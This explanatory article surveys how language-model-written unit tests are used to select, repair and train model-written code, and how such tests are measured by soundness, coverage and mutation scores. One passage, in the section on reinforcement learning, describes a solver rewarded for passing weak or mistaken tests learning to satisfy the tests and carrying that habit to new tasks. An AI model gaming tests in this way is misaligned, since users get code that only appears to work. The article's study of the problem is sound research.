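# Model-written tests as judges of model-written code

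## Why programs are judged by running tests

A unit test checks a computer program by running it on one input and comparing the result with the output it should return. Programmers have written such tests by hand for decades. Large language models, which learn from very large collections of text to produce new text, can now write both the programs and the tests from a description in plain English.

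The tests matter because a language model can write many different programs for the same task, some right and some wrong, and the user needs a way to tell which are right. The model that writes the programs is the *solver*, and each of its attempts at a task is a *candidate program*. The model that writes the tests is the *test writer*. Often one model does both.

### A task, a program and a test

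HumanEval is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, built it from 164 short programming tasks that people wrote by hand. One task asks for a program that takes a list of whole numbers and adds up the odd numbers that stand in even positions. Programmers count positions from 0, so in the list 5, 8, 7, 1 the number 5 stands in position 0 and the number 7 in position 2. Both are odd, and the answer is 12. This program, in the language Python, solves the task:

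```python
def solution(numbers):
    total = 0
    for position in range(0, len(numbers), 2):
        if numbers[position] % 2 == 1:
            total = total + numbers[position]
    return total
```

The program visits positions 0, 2, 4 and so on. At each one it divides the number by two, and if the remainder is 1, the number is odd and the program adds it to a running total. A unit test for the program fits on one line:

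```python
assert solution([5, 8, 7, 1]) == 12
```

The list in brackets is the input and 12 is the *expected output*. To run the test, the computer runs the program on the list and compares the result with 12. The program passes if the two match and fails if they differ or if it crashes, so nobody has to read the program to judge it.

HumanEval has an average of 7.7 *ground-truth tests* per task. These are trusted tests that evaluators hide from the solver and use to decide whether a program is correct. Benchmarks usually also include a *reference solution*, a program trusted to be correct, which people can use to check the tests.

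Before HumanEval, evaluators mostly graded a model's program by how closely its text matched a reference solution. But correct programs can look very different. In the paper, the Codex model solved the odd-numbers task in one line, while the program above, also correct, takes six. Chen, Tworek and colleagues found that wrong programs often scored higher than right ones on BLEU, a common measure of textual overlap. Running the programs avoids this problem, but a model's program could damage the machine that runs it, so the team ran every program in an isolated environment.

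### Many candidates, one answer

Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, solved the odd-numbers task in about 17% of its attempts. It succeeded 90% of the time on an easier task and 0.5% of the time on a harder one. A model with success rates like these will often write at least one correct program in a large batch, even when its first attempt is wrong.

*CODET* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the Codex model code-cushman-001 solved 33.5% of HumanEval tasks when it wrote one program per task. When it wrote 100 programs per task, at least one was correct for 77.4% of the tasks.

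Researchers report such figures as *pass@k*, the share of tasks for which at least one of k chosen programs passes the ground-truth tests. The two results above are the model's pass@1 and pass@100. For k programs drawn at random, there is an exact formula. If the solver has written n programs for a task and c of them are correct, the chance that a random draw of k includes a correct one is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

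where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k things out of n. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks. Suppose that 5 of 100 programs are correct. Then pass@1 is 5%, pass@10 is about 42%, and pass@100 is 100%.

A user usually wants one program, though, and pass@100 counts a problem as solved even if the user cannot tell which of the 100 programs is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues point out that pass@k amounts to letting someone who already knows the ground-truth tests pick the best of k programs. In practice, the program has to be chosen with less information, by a *verifier* such as a set of generated tests, another model or a simple rule. *Best-of-N* means sampling N candidate programs and keeping the one the verifier ranks highest. Its success rate stays near pass@1 with a useless verifier and reaches pass@N with a perfect one.

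Keeping the program that the solver gave the highest average probability per word achieves only a little of the improvement possible by choosing with the ground-truth tests. Chen, Tworek and colleagues compared the two methods using Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on short functions. One attempt solved 37.7% of HumanEval tasks, choosing by probability solved 44.5%, and choosing by the ground-truth tests solved 77.5%.

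These models are old, and HumanEval is no longer hard for strong models. Bansal, Jiao and colleagues (2026) note in *VIBEPASS* that recent systems exceed 90% on established benchmarks. The gap between how often at least one attempt is correct and how often the user gets a correct one now appears on harder tasks. In *A Single Patch Is Not Enough*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) pooled the output of six coding systems on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bugs from open-source software. The best single system fixed 396 bugs, while at least one of the six had a correct fix for 443.

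Methods that run no tests can also close that gap. Yang and colleagues fixed 426 of the 500 bugs with a method that keeps the edits that recur across candidates. It did better than the test-based selectors they compared it with. However, their candidates came from several systems that fixed partly different sets of bugs. Many attempts from one solver give a user less independent evidence.

### What a pass proves

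Executing a program is very reliable, but running a test shows only whether the program's output matches the output written in the test. If that expected output is wrong, a correct program fails. Anyone who accepts a program because it passed is therefore trusting the test to be correct.

Even tests written by people can reject correct code. In SWE-bench Verified, each task has some tests that fail on the original code and pass once someone has fixed the bug, and others that check that nothing else has broken. Software engineers screened the tasks for unfair tests before the benchmark's release. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that a strong model had failed to solve consistently. The audit found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`,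 which the description never mentions, so a fix that uses any other name fails. The percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark because the audit covered only tasks where models struggled, but it still amounts to about 82 of the 500 tasks.

A later audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, found that about 30% of the tasks in the successor benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, were also broken. Some tests were too strict and rejected correct programs, and others checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. HumanEval's tests had earlier been found to check too little as well. When *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) ran models' programs against a much larger set of tests for the same tasks, pass rates dropped by up to 28.9%.

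### Sound and discriminating tests

A test is *sound* if the reference solution passes it, and *discriminating* if it is sound and at least some wrong programs fail it. A useful test must be both. In Bansal and colleagues' formal version, a test with a valid input x and expected output y exposes a wrong program W when R(x) = y and W(x) ≠ y, where R is the reference solution. They call their reference solutions "silver" rather than "gold" because a program can pass every official test and still contain an error.

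The odd-numbers task shows how one requirement can be met without another. The table gives what three wrong programs return on three tests. The first program counts positions from 1 instead of 0, the second adds up all the odd numbers regardless of position, and the third adds up every number in an even position, odd or not.

| Program | Trivial test: [0], expected 0 | Wrong test: [4, 3, 6, 9], expected 12 | Useful test: [3, 5, 2, 7], expected 3 |
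|---|---|---|---|
| Correct program | 0, passes | 0, fails | 3, passes |
| Counts positions from 1 | 0, passes | 12, passes | 12, fails |
| Ignores positions | 0, passes | 12, passes | 15, fails |
| Ignores oddness | 0, passes | 10, fails | 5, fails |

The trivial test is correct, but all four programs pass it, so it doesn't help choose between them. The wrong test uses positions counted from 1. It fails the correct program and passes two of the wrong ones, which makes it worse than no test. Only the useful test identifies the correct program.

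*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) draws the same distinction between wrong tests, correct but naive tests, and correct tests that catch careless programs. Naive tests are common. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026) examined test files that coding agents had added to software projects. Depending on the agent, between 18% and 67% of the new files contained strong checks on what the program returns. Many of the rest contained little more than the outline of a test.

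### Whether testing is easier than solving

Programs that generate tests are older than language models. Randoop builds tests for Java code by trying sequences of operations semi-randomly. *EvoSuite* (Fraser and Arcuri, 2011) describes a tool that searches for tests that exercise as much of the code as possible. Both tools take the expected output from the program's current behavior, so their tests help a programmer notice later changes but cannot reveal errors that were already there.

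A language model can read the task description and work out what the program should return. The argument for relying on it is that writing a test seems easier than writing the program, because a test needs the right answer for only one input, while the program has to be right for all of them. For example, anyone can list the four ways to pay 5 with coins of 1, 2 and 5 without knowing a general method for counting the ways to pay any sum with any coins. Wang and colleagues make this argument, and add that the same test can be used on every candidate program, while a model that grades programs by reading them has to start again with each one.

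The asymmetry weakens as the inputs get harder. Nobody can list by hand the ways to pay 10,000 with eight kinds of coin, so finding the expected output takes the same method that the task asks for. Small inputs remain easy, but a program that fails only on large sums will pass every small test. *DuET* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes predicting the output as the difficult half of test writing. Without help, GPT-4 Turbo, a 2024 model, gave the right output in 65.8% of cases on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming-competition tasks.

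A model can be better at writing correct tests than at solving tasks on one benchmark and worse on another. Wang and colleagues found in 2025 that Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, wrote correct tests 54.1% of the time on tasks from the competition site Codeforces but solved only 28.8% of the tasks. On LiveCodeBench, 50.9% of its tests were correct and it solved 74.5% of the tasks. Part of the shortfall in correct tests on LiveCodeBench came from lack of practice, since training one model to both solve tasks and write tests raised the 50.9% to 86.8%.

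Tests must also catch wrong programs, which can be harder than making the tests correct. Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Falsify?*, gave models 324 subtly wrong programs that people had submitted to Codeforces contests and asked for an input on which each program would fail. The models did not have to supply the expected output, because a reference solution did that. OpenAI's o3-mini found a failing input for fewer than 9% of the programs, although, judging by its contest rating, it could solve about 48% of the tasks from scratch. It reached only 9.3% when it was also shown a correct program. The researchers had removed the programs that random inputs could break, so the benchmark covers the harder cases.

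Newer models do much better on less extreme cases. Bansal and colleagues tested 12 models, from the GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude 4.6 generation along with some open-weight ones, on 173 wrong programs that other models had written. Each program failed at least a tenth of the official tests. The models were told that the program was wrong and had to write a test that exposed the error. They produced a valid input 86.4% of the time and exposed the error 61.3% of the time. They solved the underlying tasks 63.1% of the time, so on difficult tasks exposing a known error was about as hard as writing a correct program. But results varied widely by model. Claude Opus 4.6 was better at exposing errors (79.8%) than at solving the tasks (73.7%), while Gemini 3.1 Pro was much worse at exposing errors (68.8%) than at solving the tasks (92.1%). Most failures came from choosing an input on which the wrong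 program happened to be right, and fewer came from miscalculating the output.

### Choosing, repairing and rewarding

Imperfect tests can still be useful, most directly for choosing among candidate programs. Wang and colleagues have a model write 16 programs and 16 tests for each task, run every program on every test, and keep the program that passes the most. With Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct writing both the programs and the tests, this raised the share of solved tasks on the LiveBench benchmark from 36.4% to 51.7%, even though only 27.8% of the tests were correct. They argue that a wrong program seldom passes a wrong test, because it would have to make the same mistake as the test. CodeT, the method of Chen, Zhang and colleagues, also counts how many candidates behave alike.

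The approach is also used for changes to large software projects. *Kozuchi Agent* (2026) describes a system that makes several attempts to fix a bug, then runs the tests gathered during each attempt on the fixes from the others. On 304 of 495 tasks, at least two different fixes tied for the best score. Some of the tied fixes may all be correct, but the tests can't be used to choose between them.

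Tests can also guide repair. When a program fails a test, the solver receives the input, the expected output and the program's output, then revises the program. This gives the solver more information than a pass/fail verdict, but a wrong test can lead it to break a correct program.

The remaining use is training. In reinforcement learning, a solver attempts a task many times, each attempt earns a score, and the training process makes high-scoring behavior more likely. If the score is the number of generated tests that the program passes, the solver can practice on tasks that have no human-written tests. Errors in the tests are more serious here than in choosing between answers, where they spoil one answer at a time. A solver rewarded for passing weak or mistaken tests learns to satisfy those tests and carries the habit over to new tasks.

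## Where a test's expected output comes from

Test inputs are easy to invent. For the odd-numbers task, any list of whole numbers will do, and a few lines of code can produce thousands of them. The expected output is harder to get, and software engineers call whatever supplies it the *oracle*.

Correct outputs also help a model that writes programs. *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?* (2026) gave five code models example inputs, either alone or with the correct outputs. On MBPP+, a benchmark of short Python tasks, adding the correct outputs raised the share of tasks solved by 3.5 to 7.5 percentage points. Every model did worse with wrong outputs than with correct ones. On the competition problems of LiveCodeBench, correct outputs made no clear difference.

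### Asking the model for the answer

The most direct method is to give the model the task description and ask for a complete test, with an input and expected output. The model then has to work out the output without running any code.

*Toward Automated Validation of Language Model Synthesized Test Cases using Semantic Entropy* (Taherkhani, Shin and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a wrong expected output from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Given the heights of vertical lines that stand one unit apart, the program must find the most water that any two lines could hold between them. The amount is the height of the shorter line times the distance between the two. For the heights 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 1, GPT-4o gave an expected output of 8. The right answer is 20, for instance from the lines of height 4 and 9, which stand five units apart.

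Ten lines make 45 pairs, so to find the best pair, the model must compare them all or use a shortcut that skips worse pairs. Either way, it has to carry out an unwritten program step by step, and a mistake at any step can make the expected output wrong.

Han and colleagues raised GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy at predicting outputs on 442 LiveCodeBench problems from 65.8% to 74.2% by sampling ten answers and keeping the most common one. When a computer would execute up to about 100 lines of code to reach the answer, reasoning through a plain-language outline of the program often did better than running code the model had written. The reasoning did worse on longer computations. LiveCodeBench has not updated its output-prediction task for newer models, which limited what the team could test.

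In CRUXEval, an easier exercise, the model sees a program and predicts what it returns on a given input. *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026) reports that models score near the maximum on the original examples, but their scores drop sharply when the inputs change. High scores on the original examples are therefore poor evidence that a model can trace a program on a new input.

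Training helps models write tests with correct expected outputs. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, rewarded two small models for tests that agreed with a reference solution. About three quarters of the tests agreed after 200 training steps for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, and after 40 steps for the one with 7 billion. After training, though, there is no reference solution to check the tests against, so their correctness depends entirely on whether the model understands the task and does the arithmetic correctly.

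### Computing the answer with a slow program

To avoid arithmetic mistakes, the model can instead write a program and take the expected output from running it, but that output may be wrong if the program is. Han and colleagues split the LiveCodeBench problems by whether GPT-4 Turbo's program was correct. When the program was correct, running it gave the right output every time, while reasoning through an outline did so 86.7% of the time. When the program was incorrect, the rates were 39.4% and 53.9%. A vote that combined the two methods was right 81.1% of the time on the full set.

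Getting expected outputs by running generated code is also circular, because a model that could reliably write the correct program would not need the tests. Han and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 20 candidate programs for each of LiveCodeBench's easy tasks and used generated tests to choose one. The chosen program was correct on 54.2% of tasks when the tests' expected outputs were stated directly, and on 48.6% when they came from running generated code.

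*ALGO* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reduces this problem by asking for an easier program than the one the user wants. It has ChatGPT write a *brute-force* program, which tries every possibility and ignores the time limit. In one task, a mechanic of rank r needs r × n² minutes to repair n cars. The mechanics work at the same time, and the program must find the shortest time in which they can repair every car. With ranks 4, 2, 3 and 1 and ten cars, there are 286 ways to share out the work. A brute-force program checks them all and finds that the fastest takes 16 minutes. With 20 mechanics and 100 cars there are more than a billion trillion ways, so a usable solution needs a faster method, but the brute-force program can still supply expected outputs for small cases.

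On 35 recent problems from the practice site LeetCode, 88.5% of the brute-force programs were correct, compared with 41.2% of the programs that had to be fast. On CodeContests, a set of harder competition problems, the figures were 72.0% and 7.9%. On HumanEval, the brute-force programs did no better (70.1% compared with 72.5%), because those tasks rarely need a clever method.

Zhang and colleagues also had the model write a program to generate random inputs, and limited each input variable to a length of ten. They used the resulting tests to choose one of 20 candidate programs for each CodeContests problem. The chosen program was correct on 12.0% of the problems, compared with 6.8% when ChatGPT wrote the tests directly.

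Small inputs cannot expose a program that gives right answers too slowly. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds one input of the maximum size, which has no expected output and which a program passes if it finishes in time. The rest of the method follows ALGO, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes the brute-force program and ten generators of small but awkward inputs. On 165 problems from the competition site AtCoder, 17.67% of wrong programs passed these tests. For comparison, the team had the same model write 20 complete tests per problem and discarded those that a stronger model's solution failed. The remaining tests accepted 32.49% of the wrong programs. These directly written tests tended to be small. One problem allows 100,000 main dishes and 100,000 side dishes, but no test used more than five of either, so a slow program passed.

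A brute-force program still depends on the model's reading of the task. If the model has misread it, an exhaustive search will correctly solve a different problem.

### Taking the answer from trusted programs

For many competition problems, trusted programs already exist, because people have submitted solutions that the competition site accepted. The model then needs to write only the inputs.

*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) takes the expected outputs for its training tests from verified human solutions. A model receives the task description and one verified solution, then writes a small program that generates random inputs of several kinds, such as edge cases and small cases. Each attempt produces 15 inputs. The pipeline runs up to ten verified solutions on them and discards the attempt unless at least two return the same output on all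 15. Those shared outputs become the expected outputs. The pipeline then runs one of the agreeing solutions again as a final check.

With ten attempts per problem, 73% of attempts were kept when the goal was to test correctness, and 90.3% of problems received at least one set of tests. Because the rule does not require a majority, two solutions with the same bug can set the expected outputs even if eight others disagree, so the team filtered the tests again afterwards.

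That second filter has to interpret failures. When a verified solution fails a new test, there are three possible explanations:

- The test is invalid, for example because its input breaks the task's rules.
- The solution is wrong, and the older tests had missed the error.
- The task allows several correct answers, and the solution returned a different one.

Chambon and colleagues deleted a correctness test if more than 20% of the verified solutions ran out of time on it, or if more than 40% crashed or returned a different output, but they capped how many tests a problem could lose. They dropped the whole problem if more than a quarter of its verified solutions still failed, or if more than 5% of its known wrong programs still passed. When they inspected cases by hand, they found bugs in solutions that the dataset had labeled correct, as well as tests whose inputs broke the rules.

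He et al. used a looser agreement rule for their main dataset. They ran up to eight human solutions per problem and accepted the outputs if two solutions agreed on more than 90% of the inputs. The process produced tests for 81.9% of 32,500 problems. In 6.62% of cases, it failed because every supposedly correct human program was wrong.

The method assumes that the human solutions are correct, or at least that two of them do not share an error. It also works only for problems that already have such solutions. Chambon and colleagues started with 12,275 problems and kept 3,928 after removing duplicates and poorly worded problems and requiring both correct and incorrect Python solutions that they could verify by running them. A user who brings a new task has no trusted solution, because a user who had one would not need a model to write it.

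### Checking a property instead of an answer

A test can also work without an exact expected output. A *property-based test* runs the program on many inputs and checks that each output has a property that every correct output must have. If the program sorts a list of numbers, one such property is that the output is in ascending order. The table shows how four programs handle the list 3, 1, 3, 2.

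| Program | Output | In order | Same length as the input | Same numbers, each as often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct program | 1, 2, 3, 3 | passes | passes | passes |
| Drops repeated numbers | 1, 2, 3 | passes | fails | fails |
| Repeats the smallest number | 1, 1, 1, 1 | passes | passes | fails |
| Returns the list unchanged | 3, 1, 3, 2 | fails | passes | passes |

Two of the wrong programs pass a check for order alone, and one still passes when the length check is added. Order and the property in the last column together determine the correct output, because only one arrangement of the same numbers is in ascending order. Few tasks have a set of properties this short and complete.

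A property can also be too strict. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a review of the field, gives the example of sorting records when some have the same key, such as two people of the same age. Unless the task specifies their order, a test that requires a particular one will reject correct programs.

*Metamorphic tests* compare the results of several runs. Sorting a shuffled copy of a list, for example, must give the same result as sorting the original. In the car-repair task, doubling every mechanic's rank must double the time, and adding a mechanic must never increase it. A wrong program can also satisfy such relations. One that gives every car to the fastest mechanic satisfies both car-repair relations on every input, yet it returns 100 minutes instead of 16 for the ten-car example.

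Models can propose these relations from a description. According to *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025), the model typically derives several relations from the specification alone, then writes code to check them after also being given the program under test and some examples. Across oracle generation as a whole, 75% of the approaches in that review show the model the program, which risks copying the program's errors into the test.

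Properties are most useful where a task has many right answers. In one problem from He and colleagues' dataset, a program must output two different numbers within a given range, one of which divides the other. For the range 1 to 10, the pairs (1, 2) and (3, 9) are both valid, so comparing the output with one stored answer would reject correct programs. A short checking program can confirm that the numbers lie in the range, differ and divide evenly. In the dataset, 25.4% of the problems needed a special way of comparing outputs. *Solvita* (2026), a system for competition programming, has a model write such a checker for each problem and tells it to verify the output independently rather than compare it with a reference.

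A checker is harder to write when the task asks for the best answer. It can easily confirm that a proposed way of sharing out the cars takes 16 minutes, but showing that no other way is faster requires nearly solving the problem. A model-written checker can also contain mistakes, so anyone who uses it is trusting both its code and the model's choice of properties to check.

### Filtering out doubtful tests

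Another option is to generate tests cheaply and discard the ones that look unreliable. With ordinary text, as Jeong, Kim and Park (2026), in *Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation*, note, researchers look for made-up answers by sampling several answers and checking whether they agree. *Semantic entropy* turns the disagreement into a number. It groups answers that mean the same thing and computes

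H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the share of answers in each group. Suppose that a model predicts the output for the water task ten times, and seven answers are 20 while three are 18. The entropy is about 0.88. If all ten answers match, it is 0.

Taherkhani and colleagues use the same term for a measure that takes less computation because it needs only one sample. As the model writes a test, it assigns probabilities to the possible next *tokens*, the short pieces of text it produces one at a time. Their tool, VALTEST, applies the formula to the five most likely tokens at each position in the input and the expected output. The result is 0 when one token has all the probability, and reaches its maximum, about 2.3, when all five are equally likely. In the water example, the wrong expected output 8 had an entropy of 1.3, and another wrong one had an entropy of 2. A correct output of 24, for a different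 list, had an entropy of 0.1.

VALTEST summarizes these values in ten numbers per test: the mean, maximum, minimum, sum and variance for the input, and the same five for the output. A classifier uses these numbers to predict whether the test is sound, and the tool discards tests that score below a threshold. The researchers trained the classifier on tests they had labeled by running reference solutions, and evaluated it on functions that were not in the training data. Filtering raised the share of sound tests by between 8% and 29%. It also raised the pass@1 of Reflexion, a method in which a model revises its programs after seeing test results, by 7% or 11% depending on the dataset.

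The filter needs reference solutions for training but not for new tasks. It may also discard useful tests, since inputs that make the output hard to compute can produce high entropy even when the answer is right. More seriously, it assumes that wrong answers come with visible uncertainty. A model that misreads a task the same way in every sample will give the same wrong output, with an entropy of 0. Catching that error requires information from outside the model. TiCoder, a tool in the *LLM-Based Test Generation* review, gets it by asking the user what the program should do.

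## Measuring generated tests: correctness, coverage and fault detection

Researchers judge generated tests by whether they are correct, how much of the program they run and how many faults they catch. A *test suite*, the set of tests for one program, can contain only correct tests, run every line and still miss every fault.

### One function and five suites

Suppose that a cinema charges 5 for anyone under 18 and 10 for everyone else:

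```python
def ticket_price(age):
    price = 10
    if age < 18:
        price = 5
    return price
```

Four small changes give four wrong programs. Program A replaces `<` with `<=`, so an 18-year-old pays 5. Program B charges children 6, program C charges adults 11, and program D charges everyone 5.

| Suite | Tests | Sound tests | Lines run | Branches run | Wrong programs caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
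| Vague | Age 10 pays more than 0; age 30 pays more than 0 | 2 of 2 | 100% | 100% | none |
| One age | Age 10 pays 5 | 1 of 1 | 100% | 50% | B |
| Two ages | Age 10 pays 5; age 30 pays 10 | 2 of 2 | 100% | 100% | B, C, D |
| Boundary | The same two, and age 18 pays 10 | 3 of 3 | 100% | 100% | A, B, C, D |
| Wrong boundary | The same two, and age 18 pays 5 | 2 of 3 | 100% | 100% | B, C, D |

*Line coverage* is the share of a program's lines that the tests run. *Branch coverage* is the share of the outcomes of its decisions that the tests reach. A single test with an age of 10 runs every line of the function but never makes the condition `age < 18` false, so it covers only half of the branches.

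The vague suite has perfect scores for correctness and for both kinds of coverage, but it catches none of the four wrong programs because they all return a price above 0. Coverage shows only that a line ran, not that a test checked the result.

The last column amounts to a *mutation score*. To compute one, researchers plant small faults in copies of a program they trust, one per copy. Each altered copy is a *mutant*, and a suite kills a mutant if at least one test fails on it. The score is the share of mutants killed, so the two-age suite scores 75%. Some mutants behave exactly like the original. If ages are whole numbers, for example, `age <= 17` means the same as `age < 18`. No test can kill such a mutant, so Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, leave them out of the count. Researchers also have to leave out unsound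 tests, because a test that fails on every program would kill every mutant.

The share of sound tests is the simplest measure of correctness, but some unsound tests do more harm than others. CodeT (Chen et al., 2022) therefore also reports a *toxicity rate*, the share of tests that the reference solution fails but at least one candidate program passes. The test "age 18 pays 5" is toxic if the solver has written program A or D. A test that expected an 18-year-old to pay 7 would be just as wrong, but probably no candidate would pass it, so it would not favor a wrong program over a correct one. In the CodeT experiments, models that wrote more sound tests also wrote fewer toxic ones.

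Researchers can also treat the whole suite as a judge that accepts a program only if the program passes every test. The *true positive rate* is the share of correct programs that the suite accepts, and the *true negative rate* is the share of wrong programs that it rejects. The wrong-boundary suite rejects the correct program and accepts program A, even though two of the suite's three tests are sound.

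A high share of sound tests doesn't guarantee a high true positive rate. If each test has a 96% chance of being sound, independently of the others, a suite of 20 tests accepts a correct program with probability 0.96²⁰, or about 44%. Errors tend to cluster in the tasks that the test writer misunderstood, so more suites would be entirely sound than this calculation suggests.

### Triggering a fault and detecting it

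A test can miss a fault because its input never exposes the fault or because its check lets the wrong result through. Hamidi and colleagues separate the two. Let p be the correct program, f a faulty one and t a test:

- t *triggers* the fault if output(f, t) ≠ output(p, t).
- t *detects* the fault if it triggers it and output(f, t) ≠ oracle(t), where oracle(t) is the expected output.

The vague suite triggers three of the four faults in the cinema example. Program B, for instance, returns 6 instead of 5 for a ten-year-old, but the test checks only that the price is above 0. The wrong-boundary suite triggers all four faults, but its expected output for age 18 matches program A's mistake.

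To measure the gap, the team collected 6,066 faulty Python programs written by five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. They kept only difficult faults, which fewer than a quarter of the available tests triggered. They then built suites from generated tests, adding tests until each suite reached the highest coverage or mutation score the pool allowed. On average, the suites triggered 32% to 39% of the faults, depending on which measure was used to choose the tests, but detected only 1–2%. The tests came from a model that could see the faulty program and may have copied its errors. High coverage was a poor guide to detection. In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) found the same for code that may already contain bugs.

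### Coverage without empty checks

Models can now write tests that run as much of a program as its developers' own tests do. In the benchmark *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), models must recreate 200 existing programs, from small command-line tools to the video software FFmpeg, without seeing the source code. To grade the results, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried many inputs on each original program and turned the observed behavior into tests. The expected outputs were right by definition because the aim was to reproduce the original.

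Across 100 of the projects, the generated suites ran 79.7% of the code on average, compared with 56.8% for the developers' suites. But many developers' suites consist largely of tests for individual parts of the code. On the twelve projects where the developers' suites tested the program as a whole, like the generated ones, the developers' suites ran 66.1% of the code and the generated suites 62.2%. The generated suites matched or beat the developers' on six of those projects. The agent also had advantages that a test writer for new software would lack. It could read the source code, reuse the project's existing tests and measure coverage as it worked, adding tests for code that had not yet run.

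The team also checked for tests like those in the vague suite. They ran each suite on a dummy, a trivially wrong program, which passed 18.5% of the tests on average. They then added a *linter*, a tool that scans code for suspicious patterns. It flagged tests that checked only whether the program had exited normally, looked for a very short piece of text in the output, or accepted any of several results. Once the agent had to revise such tests, the dummy passed only 3.7%, and the team deleted the tests that it still passed. This check removes empty tests, but a test that rejects such an obviously wrong program may still miss subtle mistakes.

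### How many planted faults frontier models catch

Mutation scores are a stricter measure than coverage. *TestGenEval* (2024), an early benchmark for real projects, reports both on 1,210 tasks in which a model writes tests for an existing source file. The model can see the code and work out from it what the tests should expect.

New software has no finished code to consult, so *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) gave agents only detailed written specifications of 165 command-line programs and asked for a complete test suite for each. The programs and the reference tests come from ProgramBench. *TestSuiteBench* added an average of 74 mutants per program, each breaking a single requirement. Most are hard to catch by accident, since 73% fail exactly one reference test. In a separate exercise, the same models wrote the programs from the same specifications.

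| Model | Sound tests | Mutants killed | Reference tests passed by the model's own programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.1% | 55.5% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 50.1% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.9% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.4% | 37.7% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 78.1% | 28.6% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.1% | 19.3% | 65.4% |

The best models wrote mostly sound tests and mostly correct programs, yet their suites missed almost half of the planted faults. Uncertainty about the correct behavior does not explain the missed faults. When the researchers also let GPT-5.6 Sol run the original program, its share of sound tests rose to 98.4%, but its mutation score rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%.

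Part of the reason is that the models wrote too few tests. Sol's suites were about 80% smaller than the reference suites, while Opus's were only 9% smaller. The models also tended to test each feature in its simplest form. For example, one program searches for patterns in several files at once, and a mutant ignores the second file. Sol tested with a single file and didn't trigger the fault, but Opus used two files and caught it.

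Other faults went undetected because the tests' checks were weak. One program can write scripts for shells including Elvish and Zsh. A mutant produces the Zsh script when the user asks for the Elvish one. Opus's test requested the Elvish script but checked only that the result was long and mentioned some commands, so the Zsh script passed.

More reasoning raised Sol's score from 31.3% at its lowest setting to 46.5% at a much higher one, for about five times the cost. Pooling the suites of Opus, Sol and Gemini helped less, raising the share of mutants killed from 54% for Opus alone to 59%.

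These scores measure how thoroughly a suite covers a long specification. They do not mean that Opus would miss 45% of ordinary bugs, because a real bug often breaks several behaviors at once, which makes it easier to catch. However, the specifications were unusually detailed. When the developers' own documentation replaced them for 30 programs, Sol's score fell from 25.5% to 4.0%.

*Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examines which kinds of behavior generated tests neglect. Four models, including GPT-5.4, wrote 14,320 test files for 895 complex Java functions, which the researchers treated as correct. Among the files that ran successfully, the tests tried both true and false inputs more than 93% of the time. They tried a missing value in 34.8% of the cases where one was possible, and a negative number in 23.8%. They were even worse at checking error handling. When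 the researchers deleted the contents of each error handler and checked whether a test then failed, the average score was 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The tests concentrated on normal inputs, as earlier researchers had also found in tests written by people.

*XREPOTEST* (2026) compares 14 models on Go, Rust and Ruby projects and reports that low mutation scores came mainly from tests that failed to run. Every model scored higher when the calculation included only tests that passed on the original code.

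Tests that run can still have wrong expected outputs. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, 623 test files failed for this reason, but coverage tools can still count the lines these files run. Older models often made this error too. Alves, Rocha and colleagues (2025), in *Quality Assessment of Python Tests Generated by Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Amazon Q on HumanEval and found that failed checks made up 64.9% of the errors in the generated suites.

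### Telling correct programs from wrong ones

Programming competition websites hold many correct and incorrect submissions, so a test suite can be tried on real mistakes instead of planted ones. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (Yang, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) collected 100,000 submissions for 500 problems and tested 19 models on two skills. *Fault coverage* is the ability to write a set of inputs that catches many different mistakes. *Fault exposure* is the ability to find one input that breaks a particular wrong program.

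Other researchers use submissions to check the tests in training datasets. *CodeContests+* (2025), a dataset of competition problems with generated tests, sampled 100 correct and 100 incorrect submissions per problem. It kept the 10,166 problems with at least ten of each and measured the suite-level true positive and true negative rates. A low true positive rate usually points to faulty tests, such as ones that accept only one answer when a problem has several. A low true negative rate usually means that the tests miss important cases.

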